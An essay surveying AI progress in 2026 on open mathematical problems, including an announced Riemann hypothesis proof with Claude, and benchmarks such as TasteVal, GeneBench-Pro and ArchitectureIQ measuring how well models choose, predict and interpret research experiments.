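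A more important result came later in 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved the unit-distance conjecture. Erdős had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives *n* − 1 pairs, a square grid gives nearly 2*n*, and better-chosen grids give slightly more. Erdős conjectured that the number cannot grow much faster than *n*, meaning that for any fixed ε above zero it stays below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The model showed that some arrangements exceed this limit.

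On September 8 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) recounts that hours earlier the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had described progress he had made on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. Their work built on a programme that two other mathematicians had started.

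On October 6 OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, reported in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt. That is a success rate of about 9%, compared with the 1 or 2% that Tao reported in March. The increase is large for seven months, although the rates are not strictly comparable because the problems were different and OpenAI counted partial progress. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Lean had checked about 42% of the main results, according to news.at's *Mathematik und KI*.

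On October 26 OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that the equations physicists use for the carriers of the strong nuclear force are mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company held back the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists examined it. The committee accepted it in November. This settles half of another Millennium Prize problem. The other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. Also on October 26, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely trusted assumption about how slow any algorithm for certain hard problems must be. A month later it released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, calls the field's two big open problems.

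The most famous result came on November 20, when Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, and two groups of Lean experts confirmed it the next day.

### Where the key ideas came from

Before any of the autumn results, Sanderson described three ways an AI might prove the Riemann hypothesis. It could connect two fields that people had studied separately, build a new theory, or work harder than anyone else and produce an enormous chain of ordinary reasoning. These categories help in interpreting the results, because a model would have shown more by building a theory than by searching for a long time.

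Sanderson's example of a connection is the AI solution to Erdős problem 1196, which concerns primitive sets. These are sets of whole numbers, such as 4, 6 and 9, in which no member divides another. The solution uses a random walk, a tool from probability theory. If every step goes from a number to one of its divisors, or every step goes to a multiple, the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set, because of any two numbers it visits, one divides the other. The chances of visiting each member therefore add up to no more than 1, which limits how large the set can be. The solution combines the walk with the von Mangoldt function, a standard tool for studying primes. An expert who hears the idea in one sentence can work out much of the rest. Patel also counts the unit-distance disproof as a connection, because the model's readable reasoning used known concepts and proved relationships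 between them.

Anthropic asked Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Claude failed, but in August 2026 its long search produced a new result about those zeros. It tried 650 ideas that did not work and used 60 copies of itself to vet its approaches, while the people in charge did little more than encourage it, according to Scientific American. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from those approaches to a proof of the hypothesis.

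The November proof, of the Riemann hypothesis, took a different approach. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, whose zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spread. It states that all the zeros that matter lie on a single vertical line, where the real part is ½. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that mathematicians already understood well. The hard estimate is an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes up to *x*, minus its expected value. Over certain very long stretches of numbers, this difference never rises above roughly the square root of *x*. A zero to the right of the line would push it higher somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. Zeros off the line come in mirror-image pairs, one on each side, so there are none to the left either.

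The idea behind the hard estimate goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who proved a version of the hypothesis in a setting where polynomials replace whole numbers. Part of his proof relies on the fact that a polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeated ones. If it has a zero repeated *m* times at each of *N* points, then *N* can be at most *D*/*m*, so more repetition gives a tighter limit. Mathematicians detect repeated zeros by differentiating, and nobody knew how to differentiate a whole number. In the announcement, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge explains that a chain of theta lifts can play the same role. A theta lift is an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another, and each lift imitates one more repetition. Claude proposed a chain of about √*X* lifts for a sum over primes up to *X*.

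Alpöge had already combined two very different ideas in a simplified case, and set the general direction by steering the work to a similar setting. By Alpöge's account, Claude then moved far ahead and found the route to the result, making dozens of suggestions as surprising as the length of the chain.

On this evidence, the proof looks mainly like a connection, using old tools in a way nobody had thought of, but people do not yet understand it well enough to be sure. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, Jonathan Keating of Oxford contrasts it with the proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, that OpenAI released in October. The earlier proof combined many ideas that people had toyed with but never put together, while the new one seemed at first glance to use "completely different ingredients." Maynard thought it too early to tell how much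 of the new proof was a conceptual breakthrough and how much was existing technique.

Most of the original proof's 17 million lines were not essential to the argument. On November 25 Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that the shorter version passed every check. Explaining the proof to people has been slower. Rubinstein's 265-page guide still relies on thirteen unproved statements, and a short derivation by Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, leaves out the central arithmetic bound.

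### Is this intuition, and would it work outside mathematics?

These results are hard to explain without some form of intuition, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose a proof depends on 30 decisions, each with ten plausible options of which one is right. Blind guessing would succeed once in 10³⁰ attempts, which no amount of computing could make up for. A system that chose correctly 80% of the time would succeed about once in 800 attempts, and one that chose correctly 90% of the time about once in 24. The numbers are only illustrative, because real systems can also notice a dead end and go back. But in a long proof, a modest improvement in judgement can greatly raise the chance of success, and so bring many problems within reach at once.

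This fits Herbert Simon's account of intuition as the recognition of familiar patterns. A model trained on most of the mathematical literature has been exposed to more patterns than any person. By TasteVal's standard, which counts only the quality of the choices, choosing an approach to a mathematical problem is a kind of taste.

It is harder to infer that the same taste would work in other sciences, partly because people supplied the questions. Somebody thought each of OpenAI's 4,000 problems was worth stating, and generations of mathematicians had identified the Riemann hypothesis as important. A model that answers such questions benefits from their judgement about what is worth asking.

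Mathematicians can also check an answer with near certainty. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, Lean's checker is a small program that tests every step of a proof against basic logical rules, and programmers have written independent versions, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in another. People still have to check that the code states the right theorem. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the paper that came with it, though Hansen thinks the code contains a valid solution. Checking the theorem's statement is still a much smaller job than deciding whether an experimental finding is real.

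Failed ideas also use far fewer resources in mathematics. Claude discarded 650 ideas in August without running an experiment. If testing each had taken 100 GPU-hours, as in the earlier example of a team choosing between research ideas, the failures alone would have used 65,000 GPU-hours, or six and a half months of that team's computing.

In the interview with Patel, Tao gives an example from astronomy of a risk that a proof checker removes, which is that a pattern fits the known cases by coincidence. Johannes Kepler found a law relating a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year by fitting a curve to six planets. Johann Bode later promoted a numerical pattern in the distances themselves. Bode's pattern fitted Uranus and the asteroid Ceres when astronomers discovered them, but it failed badly for Neptune. Although both patterns had rested on about six data points, Kepler's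 was a real law and Bode's was a coincidence. A proved theorem cannot fail on a new case like this. An experimental scientist has to decide how far to trust a pattern before the next case arrives, and the mathematical results provide no evidence that models can do this well.

Accuracy can also be a misleading measure of an idea's value. Copernicus's model of the planets, which put the Sun at the centre, made worse predictions than Ptolemy's, which astronomers had been adjusting for more than a thousand years. An automatic scorer would have rated Ptolemy's model higher until Kepler replaced Copernicus's circles with ellipses. Tao doubts that developers can train models to recognise fruitful ideas the way they train them on smaller problems, because an idea's value depends on what other people later do with it.

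### Solving problems and building concepts

In March 2026 Tao compared AI tools to machines that could jump two metres high in a dark mountain range. They could reach the tops of low walls, but could not climb part of a higher one, hold on and jump again from there. The tools had become very good at trying all the standard techniques on a problem. When those techniques left a gap, Tao found that following up the tools' suggestions usually wasted more time than it saved. Tao expected the Riemann hypothesis to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas, and thought that people working with very powerful AI might solve a problem that difficult.

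Events that autumn made much of this out of date. The Riemann proof crossed exactly the kind of gap Tao had in mind, through partial results that built on one another over about six weeks. Tao was right that such a proof might come from a person and a machine together, and perhaps right about the new connection, but wrong about the timing. According to a list that Mowshowitz reprints, Tao was still suggesting "maybe 2050" for the hypothesis 35 days before the announcement. A week before the announcement, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus said 2035.

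Sanderson's distinction has held up better. In the interview, Sanderson quotes a saying that good mathematicians prove theorems, great ones come up with conjectures and the greatest come up with definitions. The history of fifth-degree equations shows the difference. In the 1820s Niels Abel proved that no general formula can solve them. Évariste Galois then worked on a problem that Abel had, in a sense, already finished, and looked for the symmetries behind it. The French academy rejected Galois's papers. Joseph Liouville recognised their value some twenty years later, and about twenty years after that Camille Jordan turned the ideas into something like modern group theory, which physicists eventually used to predict quarks. A reward for solving problems would have gone to Abel and left Galois with almost nothing.

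None of the results of 2026 clearly resembles what Galois did. In *Mathematics has changed. Let’s act like it*, the number theorist Frank Calegari (2026) calls OpenAI's October release a watershed and credits it with "some tremendous ideas", but says it made "barely a dent" in the general problems of the Langlands program, a decades-long effort to find deep links between distant parts of mathematics. Many people who work on the program are trying to understand how the subject fits together rather than to solve any single problem. The theta-lift idea may turn out to be a concept others can build on, but mathematicians will need time to find out, as they did with Galois.

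There is no test of how well a model builds concepts, so models could be poor at it, or good at it without anyone noticing. Sanderson thinks no benchmark will ever settle the matter, because there is no agreed way to score a conjecture. The evidence is more likely to come from mathematicians who start to say that a model helped them decide what their field should study. Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, quotes a British academy's prediction from October that people will remain essential for identifying promising questions and for providing key ideas. Three weeks later, the Riemann proof cast doubt on the part about key ideas but didn't settle the part about questions.

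Tao's emphasis has moved from what AI can do to what mathematics is for. In a lecture at the International Congress of Mathematicians in the summer, quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026), Tao urged the profession to give less credit for producing proofs and more for digesting them. At Caltech on October 9, Tao called further "blind optimization" of problem-solving harmful to the subject, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. Sanderson's *If math is more than proof* (2026) similarly proposed academic credit for explanations that show why an idea is natural to try. Because these arguments are about values, no new proof can refute them, and they do not show that AI lacks any particular ability.

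### When the benchmark is harder than the headlines suggest

In August 2026, *TCS-BENCH* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on 300 theorems from recent papers in theoretical computer science. For each theorem, the model received the definitions and earlier results it needed, in at most 10,000 tokens, and had to write a full proof. Some tasks left out intermediate results, which the model had to discover itself. A second AI system compared each proof with the published one. This system had agreed with human experts on more than 90% of a set of sample proofs.

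| System | Theorems proved |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% |
| Opus 5 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.1 DeepThink | 52% |
| GPT 5.6 Pro | 68% |
| Colosseum, using two Gemini models | 71% |

AI has overturned a famous conjecture but still fails to prove about three in ten published theorems, even when given the groundwork. This is partly because headlines report the problems a model solved, while a benchmark counts every problem it tried. Laboratories may also use unreleased models and far more computing on a single problem than a benchmark allows. Limits on computing can matter a great deal. Opus 5 ran out of tokens before answering 162 of the 300 tasks, and it proved about 71% of those it finished, although these were probably the easier ones.

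Paparas and colleagues take the results as a sign that current designs face fundamental limits in building long arguments. Scores of 30 to 71% are weak support for that, and the Riemann proof, three months later, is strong evidence against it. They have better support for their claim that standard tests capture little of what research requires. Even TCS-Bench, which they built to be closer to research, gives the model a statement to prove and guarantees that it is true, whereas mathematicians often have to work out what to prove and whether it is true. They also cite an earlier test, BrokenMath (2025), in which leading models tried to prove plausible but false statements 29 to 70% of the time.

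Colosseum, a Google system that explores several strategies for each proof, solved 54% of the tasks with one Gemini model and 55% with another. It solved 71% when the second model reviewed the first one's proofs and the system replaced those that got poor reviews with the second model's own. Always choosing correctly between the two models' proofs would have solved only 72%. The models judged each other's proofs well but their own badly, so part of what looked like a lack of mathematical ability was a failure to judge which proof was right.

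### Forecasts that rest on mathematics

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about AI risk, argued after the Riemann proof that its methods should make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including improving AI. But Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that this kind of intelligence does not extend far beyond abstract fields such as maths and coding, and that models could solve the hardest maths problems yet struggle to plan a wedding.

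Sanderson's categories help to separate these views. Sanderson thinks that a talent for connecting fields need not carry over to ordinary office work, where the difficulty is seldom a missing link between two fields. But Sanderson would be surprised if the intelligence needed to build the right new theory did not carry over to other work. If the Riemann proof is mainly a connection, it supports only a limited forecast about other work. AI research may be an exception, because parts of it consist of finding a known technique that nobody has applied to the problem.

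Patel drew a broader conclusion in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on November 13, a week before the Riemann proof. Earlier in the year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away. Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, and gives the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason. OpenAI made the same comparison on November 22, when it published its record of progress in pretraining.

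Patel had reasoned from mathematics to general ability before. In an interview about three years before the 2026 one, Patel asked Sanderson whether an AI that could win olympiad gold would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson said it would be one more benchmark, and Patel now says Sanderson was right. The new argument has better evidence, since open problems are much closer to research than olympiad problems, but it still takes a leap to get from mathematics to general ability.

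Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, remained more cautious in a debate that Patel published on November 27, a week after the Riemann proof. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

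## How well do AI systems choose and interpret experiments?

Unlike a mathematician, an AI researcher uses up processor time testing a bad idea, and even a promising result may be due to chance. TasteVal, which Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, tests how well AI systems choose experiments under these conditions and compares them with human experts.

### Separating research choices from code

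Every TasteVal attempt involves two agents. The Researcher, which is the model under test, describes an experiment in ordinary language. The Coder writes the program, runs it and reports the numbers, and the Researcher then decides what to try next. The Researcher can read the task, the reports and most of the data, and can search the web, but it cannot run experiments or see the Coder's programs. The Coder is always Anthropic's Opus 4.8, so the Researcher's own programming skill does not affect the quality of the code.

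The Coder could still make the comparison less clear by filling gaps in a vague plan with its own ideas. A separate model screens each plan and rejects any that leave research decisions to the Coder or specify programming details. Another model checks the Coder's reports and sends back any that contain interpretations of the results or suggestions for a next step.

The eight tasks include choosing training data, training language models from scratch, adapting existing models, predicting human preferences, and making a model resist prompts designed to make it break its rules. Some of the tasks use images. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks themselves and keep them secret, so no model can have learned the solutions. After each experiment, the Researcher sees its score on one set of examples. Its final result comes from a second set whose scores it never sees, so a solution that fits only the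 first set will do worse.

Each attempt may last up to 120 hours and use a single H100 processor for up to 40 of them. Only time when the processor is busy counts towards the 40 hours, so a model can think for a long time between experiments without using up its processor time.

The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field, knowing only roughly what the problem would be. They then directed the same Coder with the same budgets, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline. This is a demanding standard, because it is compared with a model's average over six attempts per task.

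The set-up was harder for people in one respect. The screening model rejected between five and six plans per human attempt, mostly because they were too vague, but only about one plan for every two attempts by the best model. However, rejected plans used no processor time, and the experts' rejection rate fell sharply as they got used to the system.

### Speed and final score

The main measure is the compute multiplier, which is the computing the expert baseline needs to reach a given score divided by the computing the model needs to reach it. A model that needs 20 hours to reach the score the expert had after 40 has a multiplier of 40/20, or 2. If the model does worse than the expert, the comparison uses the model's final score instead of the expert's. A model that needs all 40 hours to reach a score the expert passed after 10 has a multiplier of 10/40, or 0.25.

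Jaffe and Sherburn average the multipliers across attempts and tasks with a geometric mean, so a multiplier of 4 on one task and 0.25 on another average out to 1. Comparing models with experts works badly when the models are far weaker, because all of them fall short of even the expert's first result. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the oldest models with GPT-4 and the newest with Opus 5.0, then convert all the results to the human scale.

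The performance multiplier compares final scores, regardless of speed. A deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the expert's final solution scores 1. A model that improves on the weak solution half as much as the expert did therefore scores 0.5, and one that improves on it 1.5 times as much scores 1.5.

| Researcher | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 |
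| Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 |
| Best human expert per task | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.28 (0.16–0.54) | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 |
| o1 | 0.07 (0.03–0.14) | 0.22 |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 |

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts. An attempt cost $282 on average, about a thirtieth of the $9,123 for a human attempt, which was mostly salary. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.0 also beat the experts on average, but their intervals include 1, so they may be no better. The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks and a model's multiplier often varies enormously between them. A set of tasks that suits one model tends to suit the others too, so the trend is more certain than any single model's multiplier.

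Between 2023 and December 2025, the compute multiplier of the leading models doubled about every 14 months. Since then it has doubled every 3.0 months (interval 1.7 to 5.0). The performance multiplier, which is based on final scores, has instead doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, and a test found no statistically significant break in that trend.

The compute multiplier can grow much faster than the performance multiplier because progress within an attempt slows down. Suppose an expert reaches a score of 0.7 after 5 hours, 0.9 after 15 hours and 1.0 after 40. A model that finishes at 0.7 has a compute multiplier of 5/40, or about 0.13. If its successor finishes at 0.9, the multiplier is 15/40, or about 0.38. The final score has risen by less than a third, but the compute multiplier has tripled. In the real data, the performance multiplier grew by a factor of 1.6 from GPT-5.2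 to Opus 5.5, while the compute multiplier grew by a factor of about 8.

The shape of this curve may also explain part of the acceleration. Experts improve quickly in their first few hours, so a weak model can improve a lot and still only match an expert's early results. Steady gains in final scores could therefore look like slow progress followed by fast progress. Between o1 and GPT-5, the performance multiplier more than doubled, while the compute multiplier rose only from 0.07 to 0.12. Comparing the oldest models with GPT-4 should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

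The trend in the compute multiplier matters more to a laboratory that wants to reach a known level of performance sooner. If the laboratory wants results that experts have not reached, the performance multiplier is the better guide, and on that measure the best model's lead is only 14%.

Splitting the work between two agents does not seem to have hurt the models' performance. When Opus 4.8 did both jobs itself, its compute multiplier was 0.80, compared with 0.84 when it was only the Researcher. It launched about three times as many training runs when it worked alone, with no measurable benefit.

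Opus 5.0 did better with more thinking, with a compute multiplier of 0.58 at its lowest reasoning setting and 1.29 at its highest. Jaffe and Sherburn also tried a version that had to keep working during an experiment until it had produced 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. This version was about 1.4 times as efficient as the ordinary one, although the uncertainty interval includes no improvement. In these attempts, the model searched the literature more widely, often wrote down a numerical prediction before seeing the result, and listed the conditions under which it would abandon the experiment.

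### What the models did less well

Jaffe and Sherburn checked whether the models produced new ideas by having Anthropic's Fable 5.0 search the literature and sort 540 of the models' final submissions into four classes. "Tuned" submissions follow an existing recipe, perhaps with different settings. "Composed" ones combine published components in a new way, and "Modified" ones change the structure of at least one component. "Invented" ones contain a component that is not in the literature, and none of the 540 did. A search through about 1,600 other experiments, including failed ones, from the most successful attempts also found no such component.

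But the human experts did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% were Tuned, 72% Composed and 8% Modified. Forty hours on one processor may leave little room for invention, or a good combination of known methods may be enough to score well. The result therefore doesn't show that models are less inventive than people, though it does mean that a high score on TasteVal is no evidence of inventiveness. Jaffe and Sherburn accept that the trend may slow if further gains require new ideas.

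The models were clearly worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. In the attempts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts began by measuring the noise in the scores. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. Without such repeats, a researcher who tries many ideas can mistake luck for improvement. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of 0.01, the luckiest of ten changes that do nothing will on average look about 0.015 better than the starting point. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made the same mistake in METR's speedrun test.

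Fable 5.1 still beat the expert baseline on average, perhaps because TasteVal's scores contain little noise. The habit could do more damage in research with noisier results. Fable 5.1 also tended to put several training runs into one experiment and rarely stopped it early, while people usually changed one thing at a time. The experts proposed about 49 experiments per attempt, compared with about 24 for Fable 5.1.

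The models also scored lower without a clear target. For four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn made a version that did not tell the Researcher how it would be scored and gave it no scores as it worked. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four tasks, neither fall is statistically significant. The experts never attempted this version. They would probably have done worse too, in which case 0.54 understates how well Opus 5.0 would compare with people given the same information.

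When the scoring was hidden, both models sensibly built their own tests in almost every attempt. Opus 4.5 usually tested on part of its training data that it had set aside, but scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0 more often looked for public datasets that resembled what it thought the hidden test would contain. The newer model was better at deciding what to measure, which is a large part of real research, but the comparison provides no evidence that the gap between results with hidden and visible scoring is closing.

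TasteVal's normal tasks are much tidier than work at a leading AI company. They have quick, reliable feedback and a problem chosen in advance, run on one processor, and need no coordination with other researchers. Jaffe and Sherburn score their own tasks at an average of 7.5 on METR's list of 16 features that make a task messy. That is about twice the figure for METR's older set of software tasks, but Jaffe and Sherburn say that some of the missing features are among the most important. However, the results may understate what the models can do, because Jaffe and Sherburn made little effort to get the best out of each one, and a laboratory could spend far more than $282 on an attempt.

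### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Biological data are a harder test of interpretation because they may be faulty. GeneBench-Pro, OpenAI's benchmark of simulated but realistic datasets, contains many such faults. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) describes one example from screening for an inherited disease. A child can have the disease only if both parents carry a faulty copy of the gene, and even then the chance is one in four. The model must estimate the risk for a couple in which one partner has African ancestry and has tested negative.

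The model gets five tables of data and no instructions on method. First it has to distinguish a real deletion in the gene from similar signals that should not be counted. Then it has to use control samples to discover that the test detects this deletion poorly in people of African ancestry, so a negative result is less reassuring than it looks. Finally, it has to estimate how common carriers are among all potential partners, although only a selected group of them took the test. In a correct analysis, the person who tested negative still has a 3.96% chance of being a carrier, and the risk of an affected child is 0.277%. A model that overlooks one of these points still gets a plausible number and no error message.

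GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the 129 problems, compared with 4.9% for GPT-5.2 about half a year earlier. The best model from another company, Opus 4.8, solved 16.0%. Reviewers estimated that a typical problem would take a human expert 20 to 40 hours, while OpenAI puts the cost of a model's attempt at a few dollars.

A typical problem contains six points at which a plausible mistake would make the answer wrong. If every problem had exactly six, all equally hard, a model that chose correctly 81% of the time at each point would solve about 28% of the problems, and one that chose correctly 60% of the time would solve about 5%. This calculation is too simple, but it shows that a model can have fairly good judgement at each step and still score low on long analyses.

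Li and Ho examined the models' work and found that the models often noticed a warning sign but carried on with the original analysis. Stronger models did not notice many more warning signs than weaker ones, but they more often changed their method in response. In one problem, a patient's test results influence when treatment starts, and treatment then changes later test results. GPT-5.5 used a standard statistical model that cannot handle this loop, while GPT-5.6 Sol weighted patients differently to correct for it. Lex Flagel, a data scientist who reviewed some of the problems, thought most of the agents failed because they were not cautious enough about faults in the data.

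OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 37.1% for the new model and 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the latter slightly higher than the earlier figure. OpenAI had suggested in June that models might reach the top of the scale by the end of the year, but this gain did not make that look likely. In the same comparison, the score on the hardest level of FrontierMath rose from 83.0% to 97.6%. The new model can solve nearly all of those maths problems but still gets most of these analyses wrong, even though many of the statistical methods the analyses need are standard.

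### Predicting the result of an experiment

A researcher who can predict an experiment's result does not have to run it. Jaffe and Sherburn tested how well models can do this, using 1,173 experiments that people and models had proposed in earlier TasteVal attempts. Each model read a description of the experiment and the earlier experiments in that attempt with their scores, then predicted the new score.

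The measure of error divides how far off a prediction is by how much scores in that attempt normally change. If scores have been changing by 0.02 from one experiment to the next, a prediction that is off by 0.01 has an error of 0.5. Predicting that nothing will change gives an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical training runs give slightly different results. The best models are about halfway between the two. If the trend continues, they will have closed 90% of the gap around October 2030.

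This is slow compared with the recent growth of the compute multiplier, perhaps partly because choosing well does not require an exact forecast. A researcher who can tell that one data filter will probably beat another hardly needs to know whether the loss will be 3.41 or 3.43.

An earlier study, *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025), tested whether models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better. Leading models of the time, such as o3, did no better than guessing. The researchers then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs with known results and gave it a tool for finding related papers. This system chose correctly 77% of the time. On a smaller set of ideas about language processing, it scored 64%, while human experts scored 49%. So a model can learn to predict results if it has enough past results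 to train on.

*ArchitectureIQ* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests models on experiments whose results they can't recall from published work. Each of its 500 questions describes an artificial dataset, such as points along two interlocking spirals, and three ways of training a small neural network on it. The model sees all the relevant code and must pick the network that will do best on new data. Random guessing would score one in three. The answers are unusually clear-cut because Ren and colleagues trained every network ten times and kept a question only if the best network's worst run beat every run of the other two.

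Some questions change only the network's architecture, such as its width or number of layers. Others change only the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the network's parameters during training. A third of the questions change both.

| Who answered | All questions | Optimiser only | Architecture only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76% | 87% | 58% |
| Opus 5 | 76% | 86% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 84% | 38% |
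| GPT-4o | 60% | 70% | 52% |
| Best of ten human researchers | 66% | 75% | 64% |

The best models did better overall than the best of ten human researchers, who averaged 51%. GPT-6 Astra's 38% on architecture is barely above guessing and far below the best human's score, which Ren and colleagues give as 64% in one place and 65% in another. But that person answered only 22 architecture questions, so their true accuracy could easily be 50% or 75%. There is therefore no good evidence that people are better at these questions than Opus 5.

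The comparison between models is more reliable, because each answered 170 architecture questions. GPT-4o, which is more than two years old, did better than GPT-6 Astra, even though GPT-6 Astra solves nearly all of FrontierMath's hardest problems and, on average, beat the best experts in TasteVal. Progress in maths and coding has evidently not made models better at answering these architecture questions. Models also don't seem to need this skill to choose experiments well, at least when they can run an experiment and learn from the result.

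### Prediction without structured reasons

Ren and colleagues call the models' intuition "empirical, not structured", meaning that the models have picked up what tends to work but have no theory to derive the answer from. Their main evidence is that longer reasoning hardly improved the scores and seldom changed an answer. Giving the models ten solved examples did not reliably help either. In mathematics, longer reasoning usually helps, because each step can build on the one before.

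This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test of longer reasoning used only 50 questions, too few to detect an improvement of less than about seven percentage points. Also, an answer may be well founded even if it took little reasoning to produce.

Ren and colleagues had Opus 5 write down general rules while it answered new questions, and kept track of which rules led to correct answers. One of the most useful rules compares how far each optimiser can move a network's parameters in the time allowed. With a learning rate *η*, which sets the size of each step, and *T* steps, Adam moves a parameter by up to about *ηT*. Adagrad takes smaller and smaller steps, so it moves a parameter by only about 2*η*√*T*. If *η* is 0.001 and *T* is 500, that makes 0.5 for Adam and about 0.045 for Adagrad. In such a short training run, Adam will usually do better because the network trained with Adagrad has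 barely begun to learn.

When GPT-4o received the 20 best rules, its score on a set of 50 questions rose from 53% to 68%. A decision procedure that Ren and colleagues built around similar quantities scored 78%, slightly more than any language model, although they developed it using the benchmark's own questions. At least for optimisers, then, much of what looks like intuition here consists of rules that someone can write down and pass on, unlike Polanyi's tacit knowledge. The rules about architecture were less reliable. The two that Ren and colleagues print in full led to correct answers only about 64% of the time.

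A more serious weakness appeared when the best network depended on the dataset. Ren and colleagues built 52 pairs of questions in which the same three networks were compared on two datasets, with a different winner on each. A model that ignores the dataset gives the same answer to both questions, so it can score at most 50%. The four models tested scored 46 to 50% and changed their answer on only 6 to 23% of the pairs. When the same network won on both datasets, the models were right 81 to 95% of the time.

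This behaviour fits Herbert Simon's account of intuition as recognition. The models have learned which training recipes usually work, and they choose one when they recognise it. This is useful because most experiments are ordinary, but the models lack a sense of when the usual answer does not apply. Ren and colleagues suspect that human researchers also understand data less well than architectures, but they report no human scores on the paired questions, so it is unclear whether people would do better.

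There is evidence that people do have this sense in the natural sciences. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested human experts and AI models on 405 questions about the results of real experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, all from papers published after March 2025. The experts answered about 20% correctly and the models between 14% and 26%. Both also rated how predictable each result was without doing the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on results they considered unpredictable, and about 80% of the time on those they considered highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever rating they gave.

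This difference matters more for planning research than the average score does. Suppose a laboratory asks for ten experiments it can skip because their results are predictable. At these rates, a human expert would be right on about eight of the ten, and a model on about two. The laboratory could safely use the expert's list to save some work, but it would still have to run every experiment on the model's list.

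The models' accuracy rose by about three percentage points when they were given relevant findings that experts had selected from earlier papers. When the models wrote their own background notes, their accuracy often fell, because the notes contained irrelevant details or misleading assumptions. Sehwag and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, which have multipliers of only 0.28 and 0.12 in TasteVal, so newer models may well do better.

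Results on the paired datasets also show a slight sign of improvement. On a later set of 25 pairs, Opus 5 chose the same network for both datasets every time. GPT-6 Astra changed its answer on four pairs and got both answers right on three of them. Its score also rose with more reasoning, from 44% at the lowest setting to 52% at the highest, making it the only model to score above 50%, the most a solver can get if it ignores the data. But 52% is only 26 correct answers out of 50, four more than at the lowest setting.

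## How well do AI systems judge which research is worth doing?

In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn set the problem in advance, so a model that beats the experts there has not shown that it can tell which problems are worth working on. That ability is hard to test because nobody knows the right answers. A laboratory that chooses between two proposals will eventually learn how the chosen one turned out, but never what the other would have produced.

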